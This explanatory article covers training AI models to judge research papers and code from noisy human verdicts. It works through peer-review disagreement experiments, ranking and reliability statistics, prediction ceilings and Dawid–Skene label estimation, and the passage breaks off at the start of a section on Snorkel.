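# Training specialised AI review models on noisy human judgements

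## Review models and the human judgements that train them

A review model is an AI model trained to judge a piece of work, such as a research paper, a code change or an argument, or to write criticisms of it. It learns from human judgements, which are noisy, meaning that another competent judge, or the same judge on another day, might have decided differently. The main questions are how much review models can learn from these judgements, whether they can become more accurate than the human judges, and when a small model trained for one kind of judgement does better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training. Most of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, because some conferences publish thousands of decisions along with the reviewers' disagreements.

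In a hypothetical but typical case, four reviewers read a paper submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Each reviewer gives an overall rating, separate marks for qualities such as soundness and contribution, a statement of confidence, and written comments divided into summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) analyses these fields. The ratings are 8, 6, 5 and 3, with a mean of 5.5. According to *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), ICLR's acceptances and rejections both cluster between 5 and 6. The authors reply and revise the paper, some reviewers reconsider, and a meta-reviewer weighs the discussion. The conference rejects the paper. A vote would not have settled the decision, because two reviewers were for acceptance and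 two were against. Chairs also do not always follow the majority. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (2020) reports that about 15 percent of ICLR decisions went against the majority of reviewers.

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a family of models on the text of many thousands of papers, each paired with its decision, such as "reject", but not with its reviews or ratings. The researchers removed author names and the formatting of final published versions, since otherwise a model could recognise an accepted paper by its layout and learn nothing about its content.

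### Verdicts, choices and written criticism

The simplest output a review model can give is a verdict (accept or reject) or a score on a scale. PaperScorer works this way. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2026) traces the approach to systems that predicted acceptance from abstracts and metadata, years before language models could process a full manuscript.

Other models receive two papers and choose the better one. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, built theirs this way because a score of 6 means different things at different conferences, or at the same conference three years later. A model trained on raw scores may learn these local scoring habits instead of anything more general. Comparing two papers from the same pool avoids the scale.

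The Bradley–Terry model is the usual tool for turning choices between pairs into a ranking. It assigns each paper a hidden quality number θ and sets the probability that paper i wins against paper j at e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj). Two papers with equal θ each have a 50 percent chance of winning, while a paper whose θ is higher by 1 has about a 73 percent chance. A program searches for the θ values that make the observed choices most probable, then sorts the papers by them. Since 1,000 papers form 499,500 pairs, Zheng and colleagues have their model compare only a sample. This ranking method does not require a specially trained model, and *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) applies it to choices by general-purpose language models working from a prompt.

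A third possible output is a written review, made up of self-contained criticisms called review points. OpenReviewer, one of the systems in Wu and colleagues' survey, is a language model of about 8 billion parameters trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Written criticism is much harder to score than a verdict, because two reviewers can raise entirely different faults and both be right. A model's point may still be good even if no human reviewer raised it. Some systems write a review first and then derive a verdict from it.

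### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

These models generally begin as general-purpose language models, which already predict the next word of a text well. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on pairs of input and desired output. For the invented submission, the input is the paper and the desired output is "Reject". The procedure adjusts the model's internal weights a little, so that "Reject" becomes more probable after that text, and moves on to the next paper. After enough papers the probabilities carry information of their own. Konan and colleagues take the probability of each of the two words and compute

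acceptance score = P(Accept) / (P(Accept) + P(Reject)).

If the model gives "Accept" a probability of 0.60 and "Reject" 0.30, the score is 0.67.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts rather than by imitating a finished answer. It produces several attempts at the same item, often with written reasoning before the verdict, and a rule gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In Konan and colleagues' version, the reward is 0.8 for a correct decision plus 0.2 for following the required format. Suppose four attempts all follow the format but only one matches the conference's decision. The rewards are 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.4, so training makes the reasoning that led to the matching verdict more probable.

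For verdicts and choices, a reward is usually no more reliable than a label, because it is computed from the same human judgement. Zheng and colleagues reward their model when it picks the paper with the higher mean rating from reviewers, so if the reviewers had the order wrong, the model is rewarded for the wrong choice. They do leave out training pairs whose mean ratings are close together, where a mistaken order is most likely. The case for reinforcement learning is somewhat different for written reviews. Wu and colleagues describe fine-tuning as teaching mainly the style and structure of a review, whereas a reward can target qualities such as relevance or usable advice, provided someone finds a rule that measures them.

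### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers, and a review model predicts the decisions as follows.

| | Model predicts accept | Model predicts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Conference accepted (30) | 20 | 10 |
| Conference rejected (70) | 20 | 50 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The model correctly predicts 20 acceptances and 50 rejections out of 100 papers, so its accuracy is 70 percent. Precision is the share of the model's acceptances that match the conference's, 20 out of 40, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of the conference's acceptances that the model predicts, 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.57 here. It falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

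A program that rejected every paper would also reach 70 percent accuracy, but its recall on acceptances would be zero. For this reason Konan and colleagues test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, where rejecting everything scores only 50 percent. The model in the table would score about 69 percent on such a set, the average of its recall on acceptances (67 percent) and on rejections (71 percent).

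AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks papers, regardless of the cut-off between accept and reject. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. For example, suppose five of the hundred papers include two accepted ones with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three rejected ones with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The accepted paper has the higher score in five of the six accepted–rejected pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Halving all five scores would leave the AUC unchanged, but a cut-off of 0.5 would then reject every paper. A model that ranks papers well can therefore still make poor accept/reject decisions, and changing the cut-off may be enough to fix them.

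Precision and recall also apply to written reviews. Precision is the share of the model's review points that are sound, and recall is the share of the work's real faults that the model finds. Someone must first identify the real faults, which is most of the labour.

### Weak supervision and semi-supervised learning

Training on peer-review verdicts is a form of weak supervision, which means training on cheap, noisy or indirect labels instead of verified ones. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* distinguishes three types by what is wrong with the labels. Supervision is incomplete when only some examples have labels, inexact when the labels are coarser than the task requires, and inaccurate when some labels are false.

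Peer-review data can be inaccurate, inexact and incomplete all at once. A mistaken rejection is an inaccurate label. A single "reject" for a long paper whose only fault is in one experiment is an inexact label, at least for a model that should learn to find faults. Preprints without a recorded verdict leave the supervision incomplete. In one of their datasets, Konan and colleagues fill that gap by counting a preprint as rejected if it uses a conference's template but never appears in that conference's proceedings. This adds inaccuracy, because its authors may never have submitted it there.

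Semi-supervised learning is narrower than weak supervision, although some encyclopedia articles treat the two terms as synonyms. It combines a small set of labelled examples with a large set of unlabelled ones, and learns from the unlabelled ones by assuming, for instance, that similar items deserve similar labels. In Zhou's scheme it is one technique for incomplete supervision, but usage varies. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation of Satellite Images for Land Cover Mapping* (2020) adopts Zhou's types but uses "weakly supervised" only for inexact and inaccurate labels, and classes the incomplete case as semi-supervised learning. Under either usage, a model trained on ten thousand accept-or-reject decisions, where every paper has a label but some labels are wrong, is weakly supervised and not semi-supervised.

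*The Weak Supervision Landscape* (2022) distinguishes the weak labels a trainer observes from the clean labels, which the trainer does not see. It sets the goal as low error on the true data, and matching the weak labels is only a means to that goal. *Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021) explains that a trainer cannot make effective use of weak labels without some information from outside the training data. The trainer has to know or assume something about how the labels went wrong. For example, if every reviewer undervalued replication studies, the verdicts alone would look the same as if replication studies really were worse.

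### Three claims about beating something

People who say that a review model "beats" human judgement may mean that it is more accurate than the labels it was trained on, or more accurate than a single human judge. They often also claim that it is more accurate than a prompted frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). None of these three claims implies either of the others.

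This is easy to see in code review, because we sometimes learn later who was right. Suppose months of use have shown which code changes in a collection contained a serious bug, and a review model classifies 80 percent of the changes correctly. The figures below are invented percentages of correct verdicts.

| Situation | Training labels | Single human judge | Prompted frontier model | Review model | What the review model beats |
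|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers label in haste; the human judge is a senior engineer | 70 | 88 | 85 | 80 | Only its labels |
| Each label is the majority verdict of five reviewers; the human judge is one of them | 84 | 70 | 85 | 80 | Only the single judge |
| Experts label carefully, by house rules that the frontier model's prompt leaves out | 92 | 88 | 65 | 80 | Only the frontier model |

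The review model is equally good in every row. Only its rivals change.

Labels and judges are easy to confuse because they can have the same expected accuracy. This happens when each training label is one reviewer's verdict and the human judge in the comparison comes from the same pool of reviewers, so the claims about labels and judges coincide. The claims differ once researchers merge several verdicts into each label or use a better judge. (When the labels come from a supervisor less capable than the model, researchers call an improvement on that supervisor weak-to-strong generalisation.) The claim about frontier models is the most likely to become outdated, since it depends on the prompt and on which model counted as frontier at the time.

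The claim about labels is the hardest to test. A test set with the same kind of noisy labels cannot show that a model is better than them, because the labels would score 100 percent against themselves. Suppose the test labels are right 80 percent of the time, the model is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. On accept-or-reject questions, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The model would therefore score 74 percent, and a careless reader would conclude that it was worse than its labels. Measuring the improvement requires a test set with better labels than the training set.

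### Predicting a committee and judging the work

In code review, "correct" could mean that the bug turned up, but in reviews of research papers it nearly always means agreement with the human reviewers. *ReviewRL* (2025) defines a paper's "ground truth" rating as the average of its human reviewers' scores. The term is standard in machine learning but a little misleading here, because the average depends on who the reviewers were as well as on the paper. A high score from PaperScorer predicts acceptance, but Konan and colleagues do not offer it as a measure of novelty or long-term impact.

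Mamba, a design for language models that handle long texts efficiently, shows how far the two can come apart. ICLR rejected the paper in 2024. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted it later the same year. A pseudonymous forum post, by river, in *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, attributes much of the outcome at ICLR to one reviewer with a very low score, though the post is thin evidence for what went on in the committee. A flawless predictor of ICLR's decisions would have put out "reject" for this paper, and a flawless predictor of the other conference's would have put out "accept". Neither output settles whether the work was good. (The conferences had different standards, perhaps, and the authors had revised the paper in the meantime.)

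A model can become better at predicting reviewers' verdicts while becoming worse at judging papers. For example, a model that learns the reviewers' bias against replication studies will predict their verdicts more accurately but undervalue those studies itself. A perfect judge of merit, tested against the same verdicts, would be marked wrong on every good replication study the committee rejected and on any paper it misjudged by chance.

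A specialised model trained on one conference's decisions can learn that conference's preferences and how strict it is. A generic prompt doesn't give a frontier model that information. If the specialised model predicts the decisions better, part of its lead may come from that information, so the result doesn't show which model judges research better. Settling that would require evidence from outside the committee, such as whether the findings replicate. Most papers are never tested this way, and citation counts, a common substitute, measure attention as well as quality.

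## How noisy expert judgements are and what averaging does

Reviewers disagree for several reasons, and adding more reviewers helps with only some of them. For example, reviewers might disagree about a paper that offers a faster way to train language models and a proof that the method always settles on a solution.

Suppose a proof has a gap, and one reviewer finds it but another, reading late at night, misses it. The miss is a random error. Such errors vary from reviewer to reviewer and from day to day, so a different pair of reviewers would have made different mistakes.

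Systematic error is error the judges share. Suppose the answers to the paper's test questions have leaked into its training data, and nobody in the field knows it yet. Every reviewer will overrate the results, and because they all agree, the mistake will surface only when someone better informed disagrees with them.

Two reviewers may also see the same merits and faults in a paper but score it differently because their standards differ. One might give a 6 to any competent paper, while the other keeps 6 for papers she would recommend to colleagues. This difference is fairly easy to recognise if the same two people score other papers, because the gap appears each time.

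Reviewers may also want different things from research. One reviewer may think a paper's real contribution is its proof, while another cares only whether engineers will use the method. They could agree on all the facts and still vote differently, without either being mistaken. Averaging their scores then gives a compromise between two positions, not a better estimate of a single right answer.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would end the disagreement. If the tired reviewer missed a gap in the proof, pointing it out would end it. If reviewers use the scores differently, agreeing on what each score means would end it. Neither step would resolve a disagreement that comes from reviewers valuing different things.

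### Two committees, the same papers

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to review the same papers twice. Cortes and Lawrence did this as programme chairs of the 2014 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, and look back on the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviewing, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee had at least three reviewers for every paper, and the paper's authors replied to each committee separately. Of the selected papers, 166 completed the process.

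| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent, close to the organisers' forecasts (25 percent from Cortes and 20 from Lawrence). Another result from the same table drew more attention. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so about half of the conference's accepted papers depended on which committee reviewed them. The two results are compatible because the committees agreed mostly on rejections. The second is based on few papers, though, and Cortes and Lawrence's analysis puts the share of accepted papers that a rerun would keep anywhere from 38 percent to a little over 60.

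Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale at the 2021 conference, which received 9,122 submissions. They chose 10 percent at random and assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split these people at random into two committees, one for the paper and one for a copy, without telling them about the duplication. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, 203 (23.0 percent) were accepted by only one committee. Two committees accepting papers by lottery at the same rate, 22.7 percent, would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent, so real reviewing removed about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would produce. As in the earlier experiment, about half of the accepted papers (50.6 percent)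 would have been rejected by the other committee, while 14.9 percent of the rejected papers would have been accepted.

The headline disagreement rate of 23 percent depends on how one counts. The 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews, and these could not produce a disagreement because nobody decided on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 203 of 764, or 26.6 percent. Area chairs could also mark a decision as one that might easily go the other way. If a marked rejection counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance, and a marked acceptance with an ordinary rejection, disagreement falls to 16.0 percent.

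Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the difference. They received answers for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the answers, the paper was borderline and one committee had perhaps felt more generous. In other cases, expert reviewers disputed the value of the contribution, or one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Random error and differences of value both occurred, but the survey does not show how much disagreement each caused. People are also reluctant to concede, and only 7 percent of the answers favoured the other committee's decision, while 45 percent favoured their own committee's.

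The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. They disagreed most about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. Judging by citations, reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ordering strong ones.

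In the 2021 design, authors knew that their paper had two sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher score. This may have increased disagreement between the two committees, though only two of those papers were eventually accepted.

Neither experiment could detect systematic error. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that select papers by counting references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would still be arbitrary. The two organisers therefore do not recommend consistency as a goal in itself. They would prefer a committee's mistakes to vary, so that no one type of paper suffers every time.

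### Mistakes of fact in written reviews

The consistency experiments compare reviewers' verdicts but mostly leave out their reasons. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) examines those reasons. It divides reviews into points and counts a point as misinformed if it is a question that the paper already answers, or a claimed weakness that is incorrect or relies on an incorrect premise about the paper. Fifteen graduate students in AI, working in five groups of three, spent 244 hours on 657 points about 40 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2023. They scored each point from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as misinformed. Of the weaknesses, 15.2 percent were misinformed, as were 26.4 percent of the questions.

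These percentages are rough. The groups chose papers close to their own interests, so the 40 papers are not a random sample. The annotators also disagreed about weaknesses that mixed true and false premises. For example, a reviewer might complain that a method's gains mean little because it was tested on only one dataset. This complaint contains a factual premise about the number of datasets and an unstated one about how many are enough, and annotators may weigh the two differently. Ryu and colleagues therefore used a language model to break 422 such arguments into stated and unstated premises, and had the annotators score 1,748 premises individually. Under the stricter of their two rules for recombining the scores, one false premise makes the whole argument false. This is logically sound, but one annotator error can cause a good criticism to be marked false.

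Still, some of the noise in reviews is plain error. A reviewer who asks a question that the paper already answers has made a mistake, whatever they value in a paper, and someone can check this without deciding whether the paper is good. The check is not easy to automate. When eight language models made the same judgements, their agreement with the annotators was only 0.3 to 0.4 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

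Other researchers judge reviews by broader qualities. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) include how well the reviewer understands the paper and supports the criticisms. Ryu and colleagues object that such criteria apply to nearly every review but are vague and subjective. If they are right, scores for reviews may need several judges, as scores for papers do.

### The gain from averaging

Suppose three reviewers each reach the right verdict 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five reviewers the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time, and with nine about 90 percent. Majority voting improves accuracy only if the reviewers are better than chance. If three reviewers are each right only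 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 35 percent of the time.

Scores behave in much the same way. Treat each score as the sum of a part that all reviewers of the paper share and a part peculiar to the reviewer. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper, measured over many papers. Under this model r is also the shared part's proportion of the variance in a single score. Averaging k scores leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by k, so the shared proportion rises to

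reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k reviewers' scores, which is the expected correlation between that mean and the mean from k other reviewers in the same pool. If r is the reliability of a single score, the reliability of the mean of four scores is 4r/(1 + 3r). When r is 0.14, the mean of four scores has a reliability of 0.39, and it would take 25 reviewers to reach 0.8.

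Published values of r are easy to misread. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites two correlations for human reviewers. One is 0.14, from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), and the other is 0.55, from Cortes and Lawrence. The 0.55 is the correlation between the mean scores of two committees, so it already reflects averaging. With three reviewers per committee, solving the formula for a single reviewer gives 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29, and the mean of four such scores has a reliability of about 0.62. Treating 0.55 as the correlation between single reviewers would overstate that reliability as 0.83.

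| Reviews | What the researchers correlated | Correlation | Implied value for single reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (Baumann and colleagues) | Two reviewers' scores | 0.14 in a subsample, 0.18 in all reviews | The same |
| ACL Rolling Review, a platform for language-processing conferences (Hatzel and colleagues) | Two reviewers' scores | 0.26 | The same |
| NeurIPS 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | Two committees' mean scores, corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers | 0.55 | About 0.29 |
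| NeurIPS 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | Two committees' mean scores | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

The last range is Huang's conversion, which depends on whether the committees had four reviewers or three.

This explains most of the apparent conflict between 0.14 and 0.55. The rest could come from differences in conference, year and rating scale, and from the correction for harsh reviewers, which raises the 2014 figure a little. The choice of papers also matters, because reviewers' scores correlate less when all the papers are of similar quality. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, but only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review.

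Committees simulated from real review scores show the same diminishing returns as the formula. Huang, an independent researcher, fitted a statistical model to ICLR's public scores and simulated pairs of committees. For 2025, the estimated disagreement was 30.3 percent with two reviewers per committee, 26.7 percent with three and 24.2 percent with four. These are probably underestimates, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9 percent for committees of four and the true figure was 26.6 percent.

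### Harsh reviewers and lenient ones

Averaging four scores is a slow way to remove differing standards, because a paper with two harsh reviewers still suffers. Conference chairs can instead estimate how harsh each reviewer is and correct the scores. NeurIPS chairs have done so since at least 2005. Cortes and Lawrence's version divides the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

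y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij.

Here f_i is the paper's quality as all its reviewers see it, b_j is the reviewer's offset (negative for a harsh reviewer), and ε_ij is the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. The estimated variances of the three parts, on a ten-point scale, are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Offsets account for about 9 percent of the variance in scores, and individual opinion accounts for about 46 percent, almost the same as the paper's shared quality. The term ε_ij includes both random error and differences in what reviewers value, and the model cannot separate them.

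The model corrects a reviewer's scores by comparing them with those of the other reviewers of the same papers. This is more cautious than subtracting each reviewer's average, because most reviewers in 2014 had four papers and someone may have received four bad ones. Suppose one reviewer is on average a point below the others on her four papers. Differences of opinion, averaged over four papers, have a variance of 1.27/4 = 0.32, which is larger than the variance of 0.24 for genuine differences in harshness, so much of the gap may be chance. Even if the others' scores measured the papers' quality exactly, the best estimate of her harshness would be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.32), or about 0.4 of a point.

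Such a correction removes only a constant offset. It can do harm when a reviewer gives low scores because she alone understands a flaw common to all four papers, since the model will attribute them to harshness and raise the scores. Weighting judges by their estimated accuracy is a separate technique that needs different statistics.

Pairwise comparison removes the need to estimate reviewer offsets. When one reviewer scores two papers, the offset b_j is part of both scores and cancels in their difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that paper i beats paper k depends only on the difference θ_i − θ_k. If paper A wins three of four comparisons with paper B, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

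However, the individual opinions remain, and each comparison now contains two of them. The simplest version of the model also gives an infinite θ to a paper that wins every comparison, so programs usually add a penalty for extreme values. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of papers, the model cannot rank one group against the other.

When reviewers value different things, their majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one reviewer ranks three papers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three papers the same θ. A user who saw only the fitted numbers would think the papers were equally good, although every reviewer had a clear order of preference.

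### When judges make the same mistakes

The figure of 78.4 percent for three reviewers assumes that their errors are independent, which is rarely true because some papers mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each reviewer is right 95 percent of the time on easy papers and 45 percent of the time on hard ones, and half the papers are of each kind. A single reviewer is then right 70 percent of the time. The majority of three is right on 99.3 percent of the easy papers and 42.5 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 70.9 percent. The gain over a single reviewer is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 8.4 if errors were independent. With a very large committee, accuracy would fall towards 50 percent, because the majority would be right about every easy paper and wrong about every hard one.

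If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, averaging the scores of k judges reduces noise as much as averaging those of k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges. At c = 0.3, four judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above about 3.3.

Discussion can create such correlations, because reviewers see one another's opinions before they settle their scores. In the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence's model puts the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, which implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the means of three scores. The correlation between committees was only 0.55, so reviewers apparently agreed more with members of their own committee than with the other committee's reviewers of the same paper. Cortes and Lawrence treat the 0.55 as consistent with their model,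 but they compare it with the 0.50 for single scores. Huang finds a similar but smaller gap between ICLR's 2021 scores and that year's NeurIPS experiment, and suggests that the statistical model wrongly attributes agreement reached in discussion to the quality of the paper. He cites a study of ICLR by Kargaran and colleagues in which disagreement between reviewers fell by roughly 9 to 10 percent after the authors' replies.

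Beygelzimer and colleagues found in 2021 that the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees' mean scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, a difference well within chance. If discussion mainly corrected errors, it should also have brought the committees closer to each other. It may still have improved some individual decisions, but these figures give little sign that it made the committees' scores more reliable. For a trainer who wants independent judgements, scores from before discussion are the safer choice, where a conference keeps them.

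Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of four such AI scores would have a reliability of 0.79. That would be impressive for human reviewers, but here it means only that another four AI reviewers would probably give much the same scores, whether right or wrong. On 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had both human and AI-generated reviews, the averaged human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822 and the averaged AI-generated scores with 0.710. Part of that difference may arise because the human averages probably covered more reviews, as only about a fifth of the conference's reviews were AI-generated.

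### More judgements per paper or more papers

A fixed budget for judgements can cover several opinions on each paper or one opinion each on more papers, and the right choice depends on the purpose.

Suppose a researcher can collect 1,200 scores and wants to know whether papers that release their code are better than papers that do not. Half of the papers release it. With the variances from NeurIPS 2014, and with offsets already removed, one score on each of 1,200 papers estimates the difference between the two groups with a standard error of 0.09 points. Four scores on each of 300 papers give a standard error of 0.15. The first plan is better, even though it measures each paper less reliably, because it averages over the quirks of individual papers as well as those of individual reviewers. Training a review model is similar, since the model has to learn patterns that hold across many papers.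 When the errors are mostly random and new papers are easy to get, scoring more papers is usually better than collecting more scores per paper.

A conference deciding on one paper needs several judgements of that paper, since opinions on other papers only help it estimate how harsh the reviewers are. A test set also needs several judgements per paper, because its labels should be better than those used for training. And if each paper has only one judgement, nobody can tell how noisy the judgements are. A sensible plan is to collect single judgements for most of the training papers and several for each test paper, plus a few repeated judgements in the training set to measure disagreement. Systematic error is the same however the judgements are allocated.

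### A ceiling on predicting decisions

Noise in a committee's decisions limits how well anything can predict them. Konan and colleagues estimate this limit from the NeurIPS experiment of 2021. They assume that each paper has its own probability p of acceptance and that two committees decide about it independently, as if each tossed a coin weighted by p. An acceptance rate of about 26 percent means that the average of p is 0.26. The two committees disagree about a paper with probability 2p(1 − p), since either one may be the committee that accepts. The average of this quantity should equal the observed disagreement, 0.23, so

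2 × 0.26 − 2 × (average of p²) = 0.23,

which makes the average of p² equal to (0.52 − 0.23)/2 = 0.145. The variance of p is then 0.145 − 0.26² = 0.0774.

Next, Konan and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean m is α/(α + β), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). With m = 0.26, m(1 − m) is 0.1924. Dividing this by the variance, 0.0774, gives α + β + 1 = 2.49, so α + β is 1.49. Then α is 26 percent of 1.49, or about 0.39, and β is about 1.10. Under this curve, many papers have almost no chance of getting in, and few are nearly certain to get in.

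The best possible predictor would know each paper's p and predict "accept" whenever it exceeded 0.5. It would be right 90 percent of the time on papers with p = 0.9 and half the time on papers with p = 0.5. Averaged over the whole distribution, its accuracy is 83.3 percent. (Predicting "reject" every time would already give 74.)

On PaperScorer's balanced test sets, the best cut-off for p falls from 0.5 to 0.26, because accepted papers make up half of each set instead of 26 percent. A paper with p = 0.4, for example, has about a 65 percent chance of being an accepted one in a balanced set. Among accepted papers p follows Beta(1.39, 1.10), and among rejected ones Beta(0.39, 2.10), because one observed acceptance adds 1 to α and one observed rejection adds 1 to β. The predictor's accuracy on a balanced set is the average of the share of accepted papers above the cut-off and the share of rejected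 papers below it, which is 80.2 percent.

Konan and colleagues use this figure "only as a soft reference point, not a hard limit", because the estimate is loose and depends on the assumptions of a single historical experiment. That caution is justified, partly because the two inputs describe different sets of papers. The 26 percent is roughly the acceptance rate of the whole conference, while the 23 percent comes from the 882 duplicated papers, of which the committees accepted 22.7 percent. Repeating the calculation with both numbers from the duplicated papers gives a balanced ceiling of about 78.6 percent. Excluding withdrawn papers, as PaperScorer's data do, lowers it to about 76.4 percent.

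The beta distribution is also an assumption. The experiment's results would fit equally well if 51 percent of papers were certain to be rejected, 3 percent were certain to be accepted and 46 percent had an even chance of acceptance. The average acceptance rate would still be 0.26 and the average disagreement 0.23, but the ceiling would be 77 percent at natural rates and 84.5 percent when balanced. PaperScorer's 68 percent accuracy on ICLR papers is below all of these balanced ceilings, though the size of the gap depends heavily on assumptions that the experiment cannot test.

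## Estimating which judges to trust without a ground truth

Averaging scores gives a careful reviewer and a careless one the same weight. Correcting for harshness doesn't solve this, because a lenient reviewer may still be good at telling strong papers from weak ones. Giving better judges more weight would make sense, but identifying them seems to require the right answers, which a conference doesn't have.

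Agreement among judges can partly substitute for knowing the right answers. A judge who often agrees with the others is probably more accurate than one who agrees with nobody. Statisticians have developed methods that use this agreement to estimate each judge's accuracy. The estimates are sound only if the judges make their mistakes independently and most judges are better than chance.

### Dawid and Skene's error tables

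Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. They assumed that every item has a true label that nobody sees, and that every judge has an error table, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. A lenient reviewer might have this one (the figures are invented):

| | She votes accept | She votes reject |
|---|---|---|
| Good paper | 95% | 5% |
| Bad paper | 40% | 60% |

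If half of all papers are good, and a judge accepts 95 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones, then a paper she accepts is good with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70 percent. A paper she rejects is good with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 8 percent. Her rejections are much more informative than her acceptances, but you can't tell this from her overall accuracy of 77.5 percent.

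Dawid and Skene knew neither the true labels nor the judges' error tables, so they estimated both with expectation-maximisation. This algorithm starts from a rough guess, then alternates between using the estimated labels to calculate the error tables and using the error tables to estimate the labels. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same algorithm to language models that score one another's answers, starting from the average score.

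The expectation step treats the current error tables as correct and calculates the probability of each true label. Suppose the tables give judges A, B and C accuracies of 80, 70 and 60 percent on both good and bad papers, and half the papers are good. A accepts a paper that B and C reject. These votes have a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the paper is good and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 if it is bad. The probability that the paper is good is therefore 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.084), or 53 percent.

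The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractions of a paper and recounts the tables. This paper adds 0.53 to the count of good papers that A accepted and 0.47 to the count of bad papers that A accepted. A's new accuracy on good papers is the sum of the "good" fractions over the papers A accepted, divided by their sum over all the papers A judged. The algorithm also updates the overall share of good papers, then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

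Each round leaves the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the starting guess matters. Swapping "good" and "bad" in every table also always gives a second solution under which the votes are exactly as probable. Starting from the average or the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most judges are better than chance.

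### Data programming and Snorkel

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied statistics similar to Dawid and Skene's to judges that were programs rather than people. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built the approach into a complete system.

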